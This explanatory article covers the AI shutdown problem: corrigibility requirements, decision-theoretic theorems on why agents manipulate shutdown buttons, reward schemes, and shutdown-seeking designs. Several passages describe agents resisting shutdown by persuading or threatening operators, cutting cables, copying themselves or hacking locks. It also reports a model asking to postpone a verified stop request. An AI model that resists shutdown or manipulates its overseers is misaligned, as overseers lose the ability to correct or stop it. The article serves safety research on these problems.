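# Incentives created by giving an AI preferences over whether it is overseen or shut down

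## The shutdown problem and the language of preferences

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that does useful work, stops when people tell it to, and does nothing to influence whether they do. It belongs to AI safety, but most of the theory behind it is decision theory, the study of how an agent chooses given its beliefs and values. The problem is hard because an agent usually achieves its goal better if it keeps running, so it has a reason to interfere with any switch people could use to turn it off.

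Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of a paperclip workshop. The agent orders wire, schedules the machines and answers email, and its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The owner has a button that turns the agent off, and decides to press it because the agent has been spending the wage money on wire. If the agent learns of this from the owner's email, it could persuade the owner not to press the button, hire an electrician to cut the button's cable, or copy itself to a server that has no button. Any of these, if it worked, would produce more paperclips than letting itself be turned off.

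Most software raises no such difficulty. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from the company DeepMind. MuZero has no information that anyone could switch it off and no means of preventing it, so whether it stops depends only on the people around it. The problem begins with agents that have both the information and the means. (Words such as "knows" and "wants" are shorthand in this literature. An agent wants paperclips if it acts as though it did, and nothing about its inner life follows.)

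### What a solution has to do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, drew up five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. They wrote them as conditions on the agent's utility function, the numerical score by which it ranks outcomes:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get someone else to press it.
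4. It builds helpers and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The third item is there because an agent that wants to be switched off can be dangerous. People press shutdown buttons when an agent misbehaves, so an agent that badly wants the button pressed, and can't reach it, has a reason to misbehave until somebody presses it. The fourth closes a loophole in which the paperclip agent could write a second program with the same goal and no button, then shut down obediently. The normal goal in the fifth is the programmers' first attempt at saying what they want, and they want a button because that attempt may contain mistakes.

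Soares and colleagues chose the shutdown button as a small, formal case of a larger property they call corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it, doesn't deceive its programmers, and repairs a broken safety measure or at least reports it. Shutdown is the crudest form of correction, so a theory that can't handle it is unlikely to handle the rest of corrigibility.

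Thornley's version requires the agent to shut down when the button is pressed, not to try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise to pursue goals competently. This combines the second and third of the older requirements and leaves out successors. "Button manipulation" here means any action that raises or lowers the probability of a press, and a "shutdownable" agent is one that stops when someone presses the button and does not resist. Thornley gives competence equal weight because if the only shutdownable agents anyone can build are useless, some developer will build a useful agent that isn't shutdownable.

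Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing the shutdown button to be pressed, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. He also ties the remaining requirements to particular circumstances, since people may want different shutdown behavior in different settings. His objection to the ban has some merit, since an agent that reports its own malfunction and suggests that someone turn it off poses little danger. But the worry in the 2015 list is about a standing incentive to get the button pressed, and an agent with that incentive has a reason to raise false alarms as well as true ones.

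### Staying on as a means and as an end

The paperclip agent has a reason to keep the button unpressed only because it can't make paperclips once it is shut down. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, in a line Thornley quotes, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Soares and colleagues claim more generally that an agent with almost any utility function has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, since it can score higher by continuing to operate.

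Thorstad thinks this argument moves too fast. An agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for human preferences, could count against staying on. Survival can therefore serve one goal without serving the whole set. This logic is right, and it shows how much the conclusion depends on what else the agent values. But it offers limited reassurance about the shutdown button, because adding goals can change which outcome the agent prefers but is unlikely to leave it exactly indifferent. Unless the agent is indifferent, it still has a stake in whether the button is pressed.

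A mild form of the pattern already appears in working systems. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded sessions of programming and command-line work and gave seven language models a way to check each request's digital signature. The models nearly always complied, with non-compliance rates of 0.8% to 3.6% across three collections of tasks. In one exception, Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and then asked to postpone, saying it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. A model's stated reason is weak evidence of what produced its behavior, as Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, but unfinished work is the reason the theory would predict.

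An agent can also value the state of the button for its own sake. For example, a designer might award points for shutting down on command, or deduct points for every day the agent spends switched off.

The two cases lead to nearly the same predictions about manipulation. Suppose one agent expects to make 100 paperclips if the button stays unpressed and none otherwise, while another doesn't value paperclips but scores 100 points if the button stays unpressed. An action that cuts the chance of a press by ten percentage points is worth 10 units to each agent, so each will give up anything less than that to take it. They behave differently only when staying on stops being useful. If a replacement machine will make the same 100 paperclips after the shutdown, the first agent loses its reason to interfere, but the second keeps it. The incentive to manipulate comes from the difference in value between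 the pressed and unpressed outcomes, whatever the source of that difference, and the theorems of Soares and colleagues and of Thornley make this precise.

### Trajectories, lotteries and utility

The formal models divide time into steps. At each step the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. A *trajectory* is one possible sequence of these states and actions up to shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, abbreviates a paperclip-maker's trajectories by listing its output at each step, so ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩ means that the agent makes five paperclips, then four, and then gets the shutdown signal. The *trajectory-length* is the number of timesteps before that signal, here two.

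An agent seldom knows which trajectory it will get, so it chooses between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over trajectories. For example, a lottery might give a 90% chance of ⟨1, shutdown⟩ and a 10% chance of ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs and may be badly wrong. If the agent mistakenly assumes that someone has cut the button's cable, its lotteries will give too low a probability to an early shutdown, and it will choose based on that error.

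A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. The numbers can also show how much better, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holiday destinations to show how to work them out. Suppose you like Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and that Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1. If you would be just as happy with a sure trip to Bangkok as with a lottery that has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets 3/4. The scale is arbitrary. With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would get 4, and the numbers would describe the same preferences.

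The *expected utility* of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In Thornley's example, an agent's utility is the total number of paperclips it makes, and it can allow or resist shutdown. Allowing shutdown gives the lottery just described: one paperclip with probability 0.9 and three with probability 0.1. If the agent resists, it gives up the paperclip it would have made at the first step but is much more likely to live longer, so it makes no paperclips with probability 0.1 and two with probability 0.9.

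- Allow: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 3) = 1.2
- Resist: (0.1 × 0) + (0.9 × 2) = 1.8

An agent that maximizes expected utility resists, and pays a paperclip to do so. Nothing in its utility function mentions the button.

### Preference as reliable choice

All this assumes that the agent has preferences, so the meaning of "preference" matters. A preference for one thing over another might be a feeling, a judgment that the first is better, or just a tendency to choose it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think of preferences as judgments that explain choices. Thornley's essay *The Shutdown Problem*, which shares its main title with the journal article but also defends a solution, defines preferences by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, and lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other.

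This is a sensible choice for engineering purposes, since people can observe what an agent does and train it to do something else, whereas its judgments (if it has any) are hard to access. Thornley's definition also differs from the older behavioral view in economics, on which a choice reveals a preference. An agent facing two options has to pick something, so on that view it always counts as ranking them. Thornley's definition depends instead on the pattern over repeated choices, so a lack of preference can show up as randomness. Thornley attributes a rival behavioral definition to the researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, on which an agent lacks a preference between two things if it wouldn't trade either for the other, and so sticks with whichever it has.

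Random choice is imperfect evidence that someone lacks a preference, because people choose at random for more than one reason. When Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked subjects the same questions several times in a row, a large majority varied their answers, even though they had been told about the repetition in advance. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, point out that someone may know what she likes best and still sometimes try the alternatives to see what they are like. They also describe a chooser who picks x over y 99 times in 100. Under a strict reading of the behavioral test, she has no preference between the two, though a firm preference with occasional mistakes seems the better description. So "reliably" has to allow for some error, and the test is most convincing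 when the choices split fairly evenly.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Even when an agent chooses each of two options exactly half the time, it could lack a preference between them in either of two ways. One is *indifference*, which any small improvement or worsening of either option would break. If two envelopes each hold three dollars, you have no reason to favor either, but if someone adds a dollar to one, you will take that one every time.

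At some pair of salaries, you may have no preference between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown, and still have none if the accountant earned an extra dollar a year. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that survives some improvement or worsening of one of the options. Preferences are *incomplete* if they contain at least one such gap and *complete* if they contain none. Complete preferences mean that for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or is strictly indifferent.

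Choices between ice cream flavors can illustrate the difference between indifference and a preferential gap. A person might sometimes choose pistachio over mint and sometimes mint over pistachio, but always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. If she were indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, she should always choose mint with chocolate chips over pistachio. If she still sometimes chooses pistachio, she has a preferential gap between pistachio and each of the mints.

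No assignment of one utility number to each flavor can describe her. Write *u* for the utility function. Since she has no preference between pistachio and mint, their numbers have to be equal; if either were higher, she would choose that flavor every time. The same goes for pistachio and mint with chocolate chips. That gives

*u*(mint) = *u*(pistachio) = *u*(mint with chocolate chips).

But she reliably prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, which requires *u*(mint with chocolate chips) > *u*(mint), and both requirements can't hold. By a general theorem, a utility function can represent an agent's preferences over a finite set of options exactly when those preferences are complete and transitive (transitive meaning that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). Her preferences can instead be represented with two scores per flavor.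 Pistachio could score (2, 0), mint (0, 1) and mint with chocolate chips (0, 2), with one flavor preferred to another only when it is at least as high on both scores and higher on one. This matches her choices, but she no longer maximizes a single quantity.

Ok and Tserenjigmid describe the same pattern using only choice probabilities. A person picks x over y half the time, x over z half the time, and y over z every time. They conclude that indifference cannot explain her random choices, and that the natural reading is that she is undecided about how x compares with y and z.

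Philosophers have argued over such trios for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the idea to a hint by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954 and a version R. Duncan Luce published in 1958. Joseph Raz later applied it to a choice between careers in law and music, and Ruth Chang named it the small improvement argument. Critics deny that the argument reveals real gaps in value. John Broome holds that it is merely vague which option is better, and Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl argue that the logic of comparative words rules such gaps out. An engineer doesn't need to settle these objections, because they concern what "better" means. An agent that chooses in the ice cream pattern has a preferential gap in the behavioral sense, even if there are no gaps in value.

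The same pattern applies to an agent with a shutdown button. A short life corresponds to pistachio, a long life with one paperclip to mint, and a long life with two paperclips to mint with chocolate chips. An agent with these preferences reliably works for the second paperclip but has no preference about how long it runs. Thornley proposes to train this kind of agent.

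## Why rewarding or penalizing the button state backfires

An agent manipulates its shutdown button because it values one state of the button more than the other, so an obvious remedy is to even out the values by rewarding the agent for shutting down on command. The reward must be large enough that the agent won't resist shutdown but small enough that it won't try to get the button pressed. In simple cases such a reward exists, but the range of rewards that work narrows as manipulation gets easier and shifts whenever the agent's prospects change.

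### A payment for shutting down

Suppose an agent earns 10 points if it keeps running and *r* points if someone presses the button. The designer sets *r*, which can be a reward or a penalty. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects a press with probability 0.5. For a cost of 1 point it can lower this probability to 0.1, say by distracting the operator, or raise it to 0.9 by annoying him. Its expected scores are:

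- Leave: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × *r*) = 5 + 0.5*r*
- Block: (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × *r*) − 1 = 8 + 0.1*r*
- Press: (0.1 × 10) + (0.9 × *r*) − 1 = 0.9*r*

Blocking the button beats leaving it alone when 8 + 0.1*r* is more than 5 + 0.5*r*, that is, when *r* is below 7.5. Pressing it beats leaving it alone when 0.9*r* is more than 5 + 0.5*r*, that is, when *r* is above 12.5. The agent leaves the button alone only when *r* is between 7.5 and 12.5.

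| *r* | Leave | Block | Press | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 7 | −9 | Block |
| 6 | 8 | 8.6 | 5.4 | Block |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Leave |
| 14 | 12 | 9.4 | 12.6 | Press |

Penalizing shutdown is worse than doing nothing. With *r* at −10, the agent would give up as many as 8 points to block the button, twice as many as if shutdown were worth zero. So a designer who treats shutdown as a punishment for bad behavior gives the agent more reason to avoid it, whether by behaving well or by blocking the button.

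Both manipulations move 0.4 of the probability from one outcome to the other. The agent therefore gains 0.4 times the difference between 10 and *r*, and it manipulates if this is more than *c*, the number of points it loses by manipulating. The safe values of *r* run from 10 − 2.5*c* to 10 + 2.5*c*. If the agent loses 1 point, they run from 7.5 to 12.5. If it can distract the operator with a single email and loses only 0.01 points, they run from 9.975 to 10.025. If it loses nothing, the designer has to set *r* to exactly 10. More capable agents will probably find ways to influence the people around them while losing fewer points, so the margin for error is smallest for the agents that would be hardest to stop.

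The band of safe payments also moves with the value of the task. If the agent gets a better task and continuing is now worth 20, the safe payments run from 17.5 to 22.5. The old payment of 10 then leads the agent to block the button, because it expects 18 points from blocking and 15 from leaving it alone. If the task goes badly and continuing is worth only 5, the same payment leads the agent to press the button, for 8.5 points against 7.5. No fixed payment is safe for both the 10-point task and the 20-point task, because their bands don't overlap. Making the button harder to manipulate widens the bands. If manipulation took 3 points off the agent's score, a payment of 15 would be safe for both tasks, so a locked door in front of the button gives the designer some room for error.

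### The general result for fixed payoffs

Soares and colleagues proved that the same thing happens for a broad class of utility functions. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for the normal goal and another for shutdown, which assigns a high constant value if the agent shuts down after a press and a low one if it doesn't. The naive way to combine them scores the agent by the shutdown function if the programmers press the button and by the normal function otherwise.

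This makes the agent obey, since any gap between the two constants is enough to make it shut down after a press. The problem arises at the earlier action, when the agent can still influence whether the button is pressed. It then compares the high constant with the utility it expects from its normal goal. The scale of a single utility function is arbitrary, but when a designer combines two functions, their relative levels strongly affect what the agent chooses.

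Take any action that does some damage to the normal goal and makes a press less likely. Soares and colleagues showed that there is a threshold such that, if the shutdown payoff is below it, the agent prefers this action to its default. For any costly action that makes a press more likely, there is likewise a threshold above which the agent prefers to take it. The lower threshold is

*v* − *qχ*/*δ*,

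where *v* is the value of the unpressed outcome after manipulating, *q* is the chance of no press if the agent leaves the button alone, *χ* (the Greek letter chi) is the cost of manipulating, and *δ* is the change in the probability of a press. With the numbers from the example, this comes to 9 − (0.5 × 1)/0.4 = 7.75.

That differs from 7.5 because Soares and colleagues count the loss from interfering with the button as damage to the normal goal, which no longer matters once someone presses the button. This affects the upper threshold more, lowering it from 12.5 to 10.25, because an agent that gets its own button pressed usually avoids the loss.

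The proofs don't depend on the agent doing anything sinister. For example, an agent might put extra effort into making sure that a program it writes also obeys shutdown commands. This reassures the programmers and makes them less likely to press the button, but nobody would call it manipulation. The theorems therefore show that a badly set payoff rewards influencing the button in general, and whether that influence is harmful depends on the methods available to the agent.

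In this model, a safe payoff is the most the agent could get from its normal goal if nobody presses the button, which is 10 in the example. Soares and colleagues pointed out that programmers may not know this figure when they build the agent, and that it can change a great deal while the agent runs. If the agent wins a lottery, it can expect more from its normal goal than from shutdown, so it has a reason to protect itself. If it suffers a large loss, it has a reason to get the button pressed. These problems led Soares and colleagues to examine a payoff that adjusts as the agent's expectations change.

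*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies an agent whose utility is the sum of a value for being on or off and a value for its task. It proves that no fixed value for being off can keep the agent both from blocking a shutdown that a human has ordered and from causing one when she has told it to stay on, whatever the tasks are, so the value has to change with her command.

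Even then, the bonus for obeying has to exceed anything the agent could gain on its task by disobeying. If disobedience can gain 10 points per task, a bonus of 11 is enough for one task but not for three, and the designer may not know how many tasks are coming. An infinite bonus would not work either. Infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5, so the agent could not tell a good way of obeying from a bad one. Benavoli and colleagues instead give the command strict priority over the task. However, they treat the command as fixed, so their model does not cover an agent that persuades the human to give a different one.

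A fixed value can also arise without anyone choosing it. Suppose an agent learns its values from examples of human preferences that don't record whether the human had asked for a shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues expect the agent to learn whichever preference is more common in the data. It would then prefer being on or being off regardless of whether a human had asked for a shutdown.

Ordinary rewards can have the same effect. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an example from Martin and colleagues, in which an agent receives negative rewards everywhere except in a shutdown state, where the reward is zero. The agent shuts itself down as soon as it can. Suppose such an agent receives −1 point per step and has ten steps left, so continuing is worth −10. Adding 2 points to each step would make continuing worth +10, and the agent would resist shutdown.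 The change wouldn't affect how it ranks courses of action that keep it running for the same number of steps, since they would all gain the same amount.

A system that learns from rewards can also learn to avoid or seek interruptions if it is repeatedly interrupted during training, according to a result by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong cited in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026).

### Leave, Prevent or Cause

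The results so far apply to agents that maximize expected utility, so another kind of agent might avoid the problem. Thornley proved three theorems from weaker assumptions in a 2024 article in *Philosophical Studies*. These theorems also describe what the agent will do, while the earlier results describe what its utility function gives it an incentive to do.

In the First Theorem, the agent chooses among three actions. *Leave* doesn't interfere with the button, *Prevent* makes a press less likely, and *Cause* makes a press more likely. (Thorstad calls the last one Press.) The agent assigns a press probability *g* under Leave, *f* under Prevent and *h* under Cause, with *f* < *g* < *h*. In the running example these are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. The actions affect only the chance of a press, so the agent gives up nothing by manipulating the button. This is the case in which the safe band has shrunk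 to a point.

Thornley assumes six things about the agent:

- **Option Set Independence:** its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
- **Backward Induction:** it predicts what it would get or choose at the next step, and evaluates its present actions accordingly.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** it is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button.
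- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** if it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't care how probability is divided between them.
- **Transitivity:** its preferences chain together, so that X over Y and Y over Z give X over Z.
- **Better Chances:** it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

The assumption about attempted manipulation is weaker than its name may suggest. It allows the agent to care to any degree about whether the button ends up pressed, and only rules out a further concern about having tried to influence the button. The 10-point agent, similarly, had no objection to distracting the operator apart from what it gave up to do so. The listed assumptions don't require the agent to maximize expected utility or to have complete preferences.

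Given these assumptions, an agent that prefers the unpressed outcome will reliably choose Prevent, and an agent that prefers the pressed outcome will reliably choose Cause. The proof for the first agent goes as follows.

1. The agent could reach the pressed outcome after choosing Leave, Prevent or Cause. These three versions differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button, so the agent is indifferent between them. The same goes for the three versions of the unpressed outcome.
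2. By Transitivity, if it prefers the unpressed outcome to the pressed one after any of the three actions, it does so after all of them.
3. By Better Chances, it would rather have a pressed outcome with the low probability *f* than with the higher probabilities *g* or *h*.
4. By Backward Induction, it sees Prevent as the lottery with probability *f* of a press, Leave as the one with probability *g*, and Cause as the one with probability *h*. It therefore prefers Prevent and chooses it every time.

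If the agent prefers the pressed outcome, steps 3 and 4 are reversed and it chooses Cause. The numerical example is consistent with the proof. If continuing is worth 10, shutdown is worth 6 and manipulation itself doesn't lower the agent's utility, then Leave gives 8, Prevent gives 9.6 and Cause gives 6.4, so the agent chooses Prevent. The proof uses only the agent's preference for one outcome over the other, not these numbers.

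Some decision theorists deny that rationality requires certain items on this list. That matters less here than in a debate about rational choice, because an engineer wants to know whether the agent will have these properties. Thornley argues that an agent without Backward Induction couldn't think even one step ahead, and that sensible action under uncertainty requires some version of Better Chances. Both claims seem right for any agent worth building. He is less sure that Transitivity is indispensable, but doesn't see how dropping it would keep the agent from manipulating.

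### Agents that discriminate finely

The First Theorem does not apply to agents with no preference between the pressed and unpressed outcomes. If such agents were common, the theorem would not be a problem. But the Second Theorem shows that they are rare among agents with complete preferences, and that they become rarer as agents distinguish more finely between outcomes.

It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so an agent with no preference between X and Y must be indifferent between them. By Transitivity, anything it prefers to one it also prefers to the other, and anything it likes less than one it also likes less than the other.

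Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. It can live a short or long life and discover zero to five facts in either, and among lives of the same length it prefers those with more facts. That gives 6 short lives, 6 long lives and 36 short-long pairs. The agent can be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life. If it were indifferent between a short life and two long ones, it would have to be indifferent between those two long lives, but it prefers the one with more facts. So it is indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs and prefers one life to the other in at least 30.

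The share of pairs that can be ties falls as the agent makes finer distinctions. An agent that only distinguishes success from failure could be indifferent in half of its 4 pairs. One that counts facts from zero to a hundred has 10,201 pairs and at most 101 ties, which is less than 1%. A designer could reduce the number of preferences by making the agent's distinctions cruder, but then it wouldn't be much use at finding facts. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley calls the point at which short and long lives tie a "knife edge", and expects an agent with complete preferences to be on it rarely.

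The number of pairs doesn't predict the agent's behavior, though, because the agent may seldom face most of the 36. Thornley himself calls the example "unduly precise". A useful agent needs many preferences among lives of the same length, but not this exact ranking. A larger gap in the argument is that a preference can be too weak to affect what the agent does. In the numerical example, the agent prefers to keep running when *r* is 8, but it leaves the button alone because it would lose more by blocking it than it would gain. Together, the first two theorems imply manipulation only when the agent would lose little or nothing by it.

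### Patience and what the agent will pay

Interfering with a shutdown button usually uses up resources. An agent that spends an hour persuading the operator loses an hour of work, and Thornley calls this kind of loss a resource-preserving reason to leave the button alone. The Third Theorem is about whether designers can rely on such reasons. It keeps the assumptions of Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and gives each timestep a utility that measures how well the agent achieves its goal at that step. It also assumes **Pareto Indifference**, which means the agent is indifferent between two trajectories with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown.

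It also concerns agents that are patient, meaning they sometimes accept less utility now for more later. The notation ⟨*i*, *j*⟩ stands for a life with utility *i* now and *j* later, leaving out the steps around them. A patient agent will give up *e* now if it gains enough later, so it prefers ⟨*i* − *e*, *j* + *ke*⟩ to ⟨*i*, *j*⟩ for some number *k*. It will also turn down an extra *e* now if accepting would reduce its later utility by enough, so it prefers ⟨*i*, *j*⟩ to ⟨*i* + *e*, *j* − *le*⟩ for some number *l*.

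The life ⟨*i*, shutdown⟩ starts the same way as ⟨*i*, *j*⟩, but a button press ends it before the agent can get *j*. Because the agent's preferences are complete, it must prefer ⟨*i*, *j*⟩, prefer ⟨*i*, shutdown⟩, or be indifferent between them.

- It prefers to continue. It likes ⟨*i* − *e*, *j* + *ke*⟩ even better than ⟨*i*, *j*⟩, so it will give up *e* now to have that life and not the shutdown.
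- It prefers shutdown. It likes ⟨*i* + *e*, *j* − *le*⟩ even less than ⟨*i*, *j*⟩, so it will pass up an extra *e* now to have the shutdown and not that life.
- It is indifferent, in which case it will do both.

So every patient agent with complete preferences would, in some situations, sacrifice part of its goal to influence when it shuts down. The theorem doesn't show that the agent will face one of those situations.

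How much the agent will sacrifice to prevent shutdown depends on how patient it is. Thornley supposes that the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which is a low standard for a useful agent. He also supposes that it doesn't care whether it shuts down now or after one more step in which it finds nothing. It then prefers finding no facts at the first step and 101 at the second to finding 50 facts and then shutting down. It will therefore put everything it could have used to find those 50 facts into preventing the shutdown.

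An agent that values a fact one step later at half a fact now would sacrifice up to 50 facts in this case. The limit rises to 90 if it values the later fact at 0.9 of a fact now, and to 100 if it doesn't discount the future.

This suggests building impatient agents, which designers could try to do by rewarding later results less. If the agent valued a fact one step later at a tenth of a fact now, it would sacrifice only 10 facts to avoid the shutdown. But it would also take one fact now over nine facts a step later and neglect most projects that need preparation. An agent with no patience would do whatever had the best immediate result, and because each action begins a new timestep, "immediate" could mean the next click or keystroke.

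Thornley thinks the approach has some promise if people can ensure that manipulating the button always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to. That may be feasible for a weak agent in a well-guarded system. It gets harder as agents take on long projects, which require patience and often give agents the access and skills to manipulate the button with little sacrifice.

### Which assumption to give up

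Since the theorems are valid, a designer who wants to be sure that an agent won't manipulate its button has to make at least one of the theorems' assumptions false. For each assumption, Thornley asks whether a useful agent could be trained to violate it and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. In the 2024 article, he found no assumption that clearly passed both tests.

A natural candidate is Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Designers could train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, whatever the result. In the numerical example, a 9-point penalty for manipulation raises its total cost to 10, so the safe band runs from −15 to 35. Almost any sensible reward for shutdown would fall within that band.

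That is an improvement, but it applies only to actions that the agent treats as manipulation. An agent that has learned not to block the operator's path to the button may still be willing to mislead him, recruit another agent or set up a decoy button, and it could still lose just 1 point for each of these. Thornley doubts that anyone could tell from good behavior in training whether the agent had learned a general aversion to manipulation or a collection of specific aversions. This is difficult partly because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. Thornley points out in the later paper that an agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, while one that avoids it by satisfying the user is not.

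The aversion may also be too weak. If continuing became worth 100 points while shutdown stayed at 10, blocking the button would gain the agent 36 points, far more than the total of 10 it would lose by doing so.

Soares and colleagues had objected to penalties on similar grounds. An agent that still wants to influence its programmers has a reason to search for methods that the definition of manipulation doesn't cover, and they considered it a mistake to build an agent that runs such a search, even if the search is likely to fail. They compared the approach to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. Their objection shows why a penalty alone gives limited assurance, but it seems too strict as an argument against using penalties at all. Designers can combine several safeguards, and Thornley himself counts an aversion to resisting shutdown among the likely defenses.

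Thorstad objects that an agent that respects human preferences would already violate this assumption once someone asks it to shut down. He also describes an agent that instead treats the request as evidence that continuing would turn out badly. This agent can satisfy all of Thornley's assumptions and still shut down willingly, because the request lowers the value it places on continuing.

Other proposals give up other assumptions. Thornley classifies compensation schemes, which adjust the reward to match whatever the agent would lose, as violations of Option Set Independence. He proposes giving up Completeness instead. The fact-finding agent could then prefer more facts to fewer between lives of the same length and still have no preference in any of the 36 pairs, because its lack of preference would be a gap that extra facts don't turn into a preference. The First Theorem doesn't assume Completeness,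 so it would still hold, but it applies only to agents that prefer one state of the button to the other.

Designers who make shutdown the agent's goal don't have to reject any of the assumptions. Their agent prefers that the button be pressed, so by the First Theorem it will try to get the button pressed, and the designers have to make sure it can do so harmlessly.

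## The case for making shutdown a goal or a top priority

An agent that wants its owner to switch it off has no reason to resist shutdown. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) therefore propose building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an agent would press its own shutdown button immediately if it could, so the designers would put the button out of reach and let the agent earn access to it.

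### Working for a shutdown

Suppose the owner of the paperclip workshop locks the shutdown button in a safe and promises to open it once the agent has made 10,000 paperclips. The agent does not value paperclips, but making them is its best way to reach the button. Goldstein and Robinson call this "beneficial goal misalignment", because nobody shares the agent's goal, but the steps toward it are useful.

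The barriers also reveal when the agent has gained a dangerous skill. Designers who worry that it might learn to hack can fit the safe with a cryptographic lock. If they worry that it might get onto the internet, they can put the shutdown instructions on a website. An agent without these skills has to work for its shutdown, while one that acquires them can shut itself down. When the owner finds the agent switched off, he loses some paperclips but learns that it could hack, a skill that a paperclip maximizer would have a reason to hide.

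An agent that prioritizes shutdown takes whichever route is most likely to lead to it. If the chance of shutdown is 95% when it does its job, 10% when it attacks the lock on the safe, and 60% when it threatens its owner, it does its job. If its hacking improves and attacking the lock would work 99% of the time, it opens the safe instead. If it still can't reliably break the lock but threats would work 97% of the time, it threatens its owner. The designers therefore have to keep every harmful route less reliable than the harmless ones.

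Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is easier to specify than most goals. Nobody can define human flourishing precisely enough to train an agent to promote it, but a designer can define shutdown as computing use below some threshold, and can reward the agent in training whenever it presses a shutdown button. They admit that the agent might instead learn to value pressing the button, and disconnect it so that it can keep pressing.

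The pseudonymous writer Gwern raised a more basic doubt in an online discussion of Goldstein and Robinson's draft. An agent rewarded for pressing a button in one simple training environment may learn to press it there without learning to seek shutdown anywhere else. The reply was that designers can give an agent built on a language model its goal in plain English. That helps, but a prompt is only one influence on what a model does. A model previously trained to complete every objective might delay shutdown until it had finished everything else.

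The goal of shutting down also has a natural end point. An agent with the goal of making a thousand paperclips can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, so it may keep counting them or making spares, using up resources that people need. An agent with the goal of shutting down knows that it hasn't succeeded while it is still thinking, and it can't double-check once it has shut down.

### A safety valve

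In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) gives the agent a second goal of shutting down if it can and otherwise being as helpful as possible. He compares this to a safety valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high.

The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, with a simple, fast shutdown button just outside it. The outer one is as strong as the designers can make it. For each dangerous skill, the designers try to build an exit from the inner sandbox that requires less of that skill than causing damage would. If they fear manipulation, for example, they can set puzzles about what other people are thinking and let the agent out of the inner sandbox when it solves them.

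The agent's instructions are to shut down "gracefully and quickly". Otherwise it might blow up the world, create other AI systems to make sure it stays off, or spend months preparing a perfect attempt. The exact wording of the goal matters too. An agent whose only goal is to press the button may find a way to press it without shutting down, and one whose only goal is to shut down may do so destructively. Conitzer suggests asking it to shut itself down by pressing the button.

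Most shutdown schemes need a person to notice that an agent has become dangerous and then to switch it off, even if it is making a lot of money. Conitzer's needs neither, at least for the first shutdown. He sketches a proof that developers will never create a dangerous agent if, for every dangerous level of ability:

- some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox;
- the developers test an agent between those two levels before they try anything stronger;
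- that agent escapes and presses the button immediately;
- the developers then stop building stronger agents.

Suppose an agent needs a skill of 10 to manipulate its operator and 6 to solve the puzzles that let it shut itself down. The developers test an agent with a skill of 8, it shuts itself down, and they never build one with a skill of 10. But skill might jump from 5 to 11 between versions, or the developers might overlook a dangerous skill and include no puzzle for it. After a shutdown, they would also be tempted to make the puzzles harder and try again. Conitzer calls his assumptions strong and offers the proof mainly to show how many conditions must hold.

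He also worries that an agent might find the exit only after people have come to depend on the agent, so he prefers puzzles that an agent either solves right away or never solves.

### Threats, harm and restarts

An agent that wants shutdown may do damage to get it, and this danger motivates the third requirement of Soares and colleagues. One reader of Goldstein and Robinson's draft argued that for hard tasks, such as automating safety research, it is far easier to fail catastrophically than to succeed. The reader also saw no compelling reason for the agent to stop at threats, as long as it could do further harm if people left it running.

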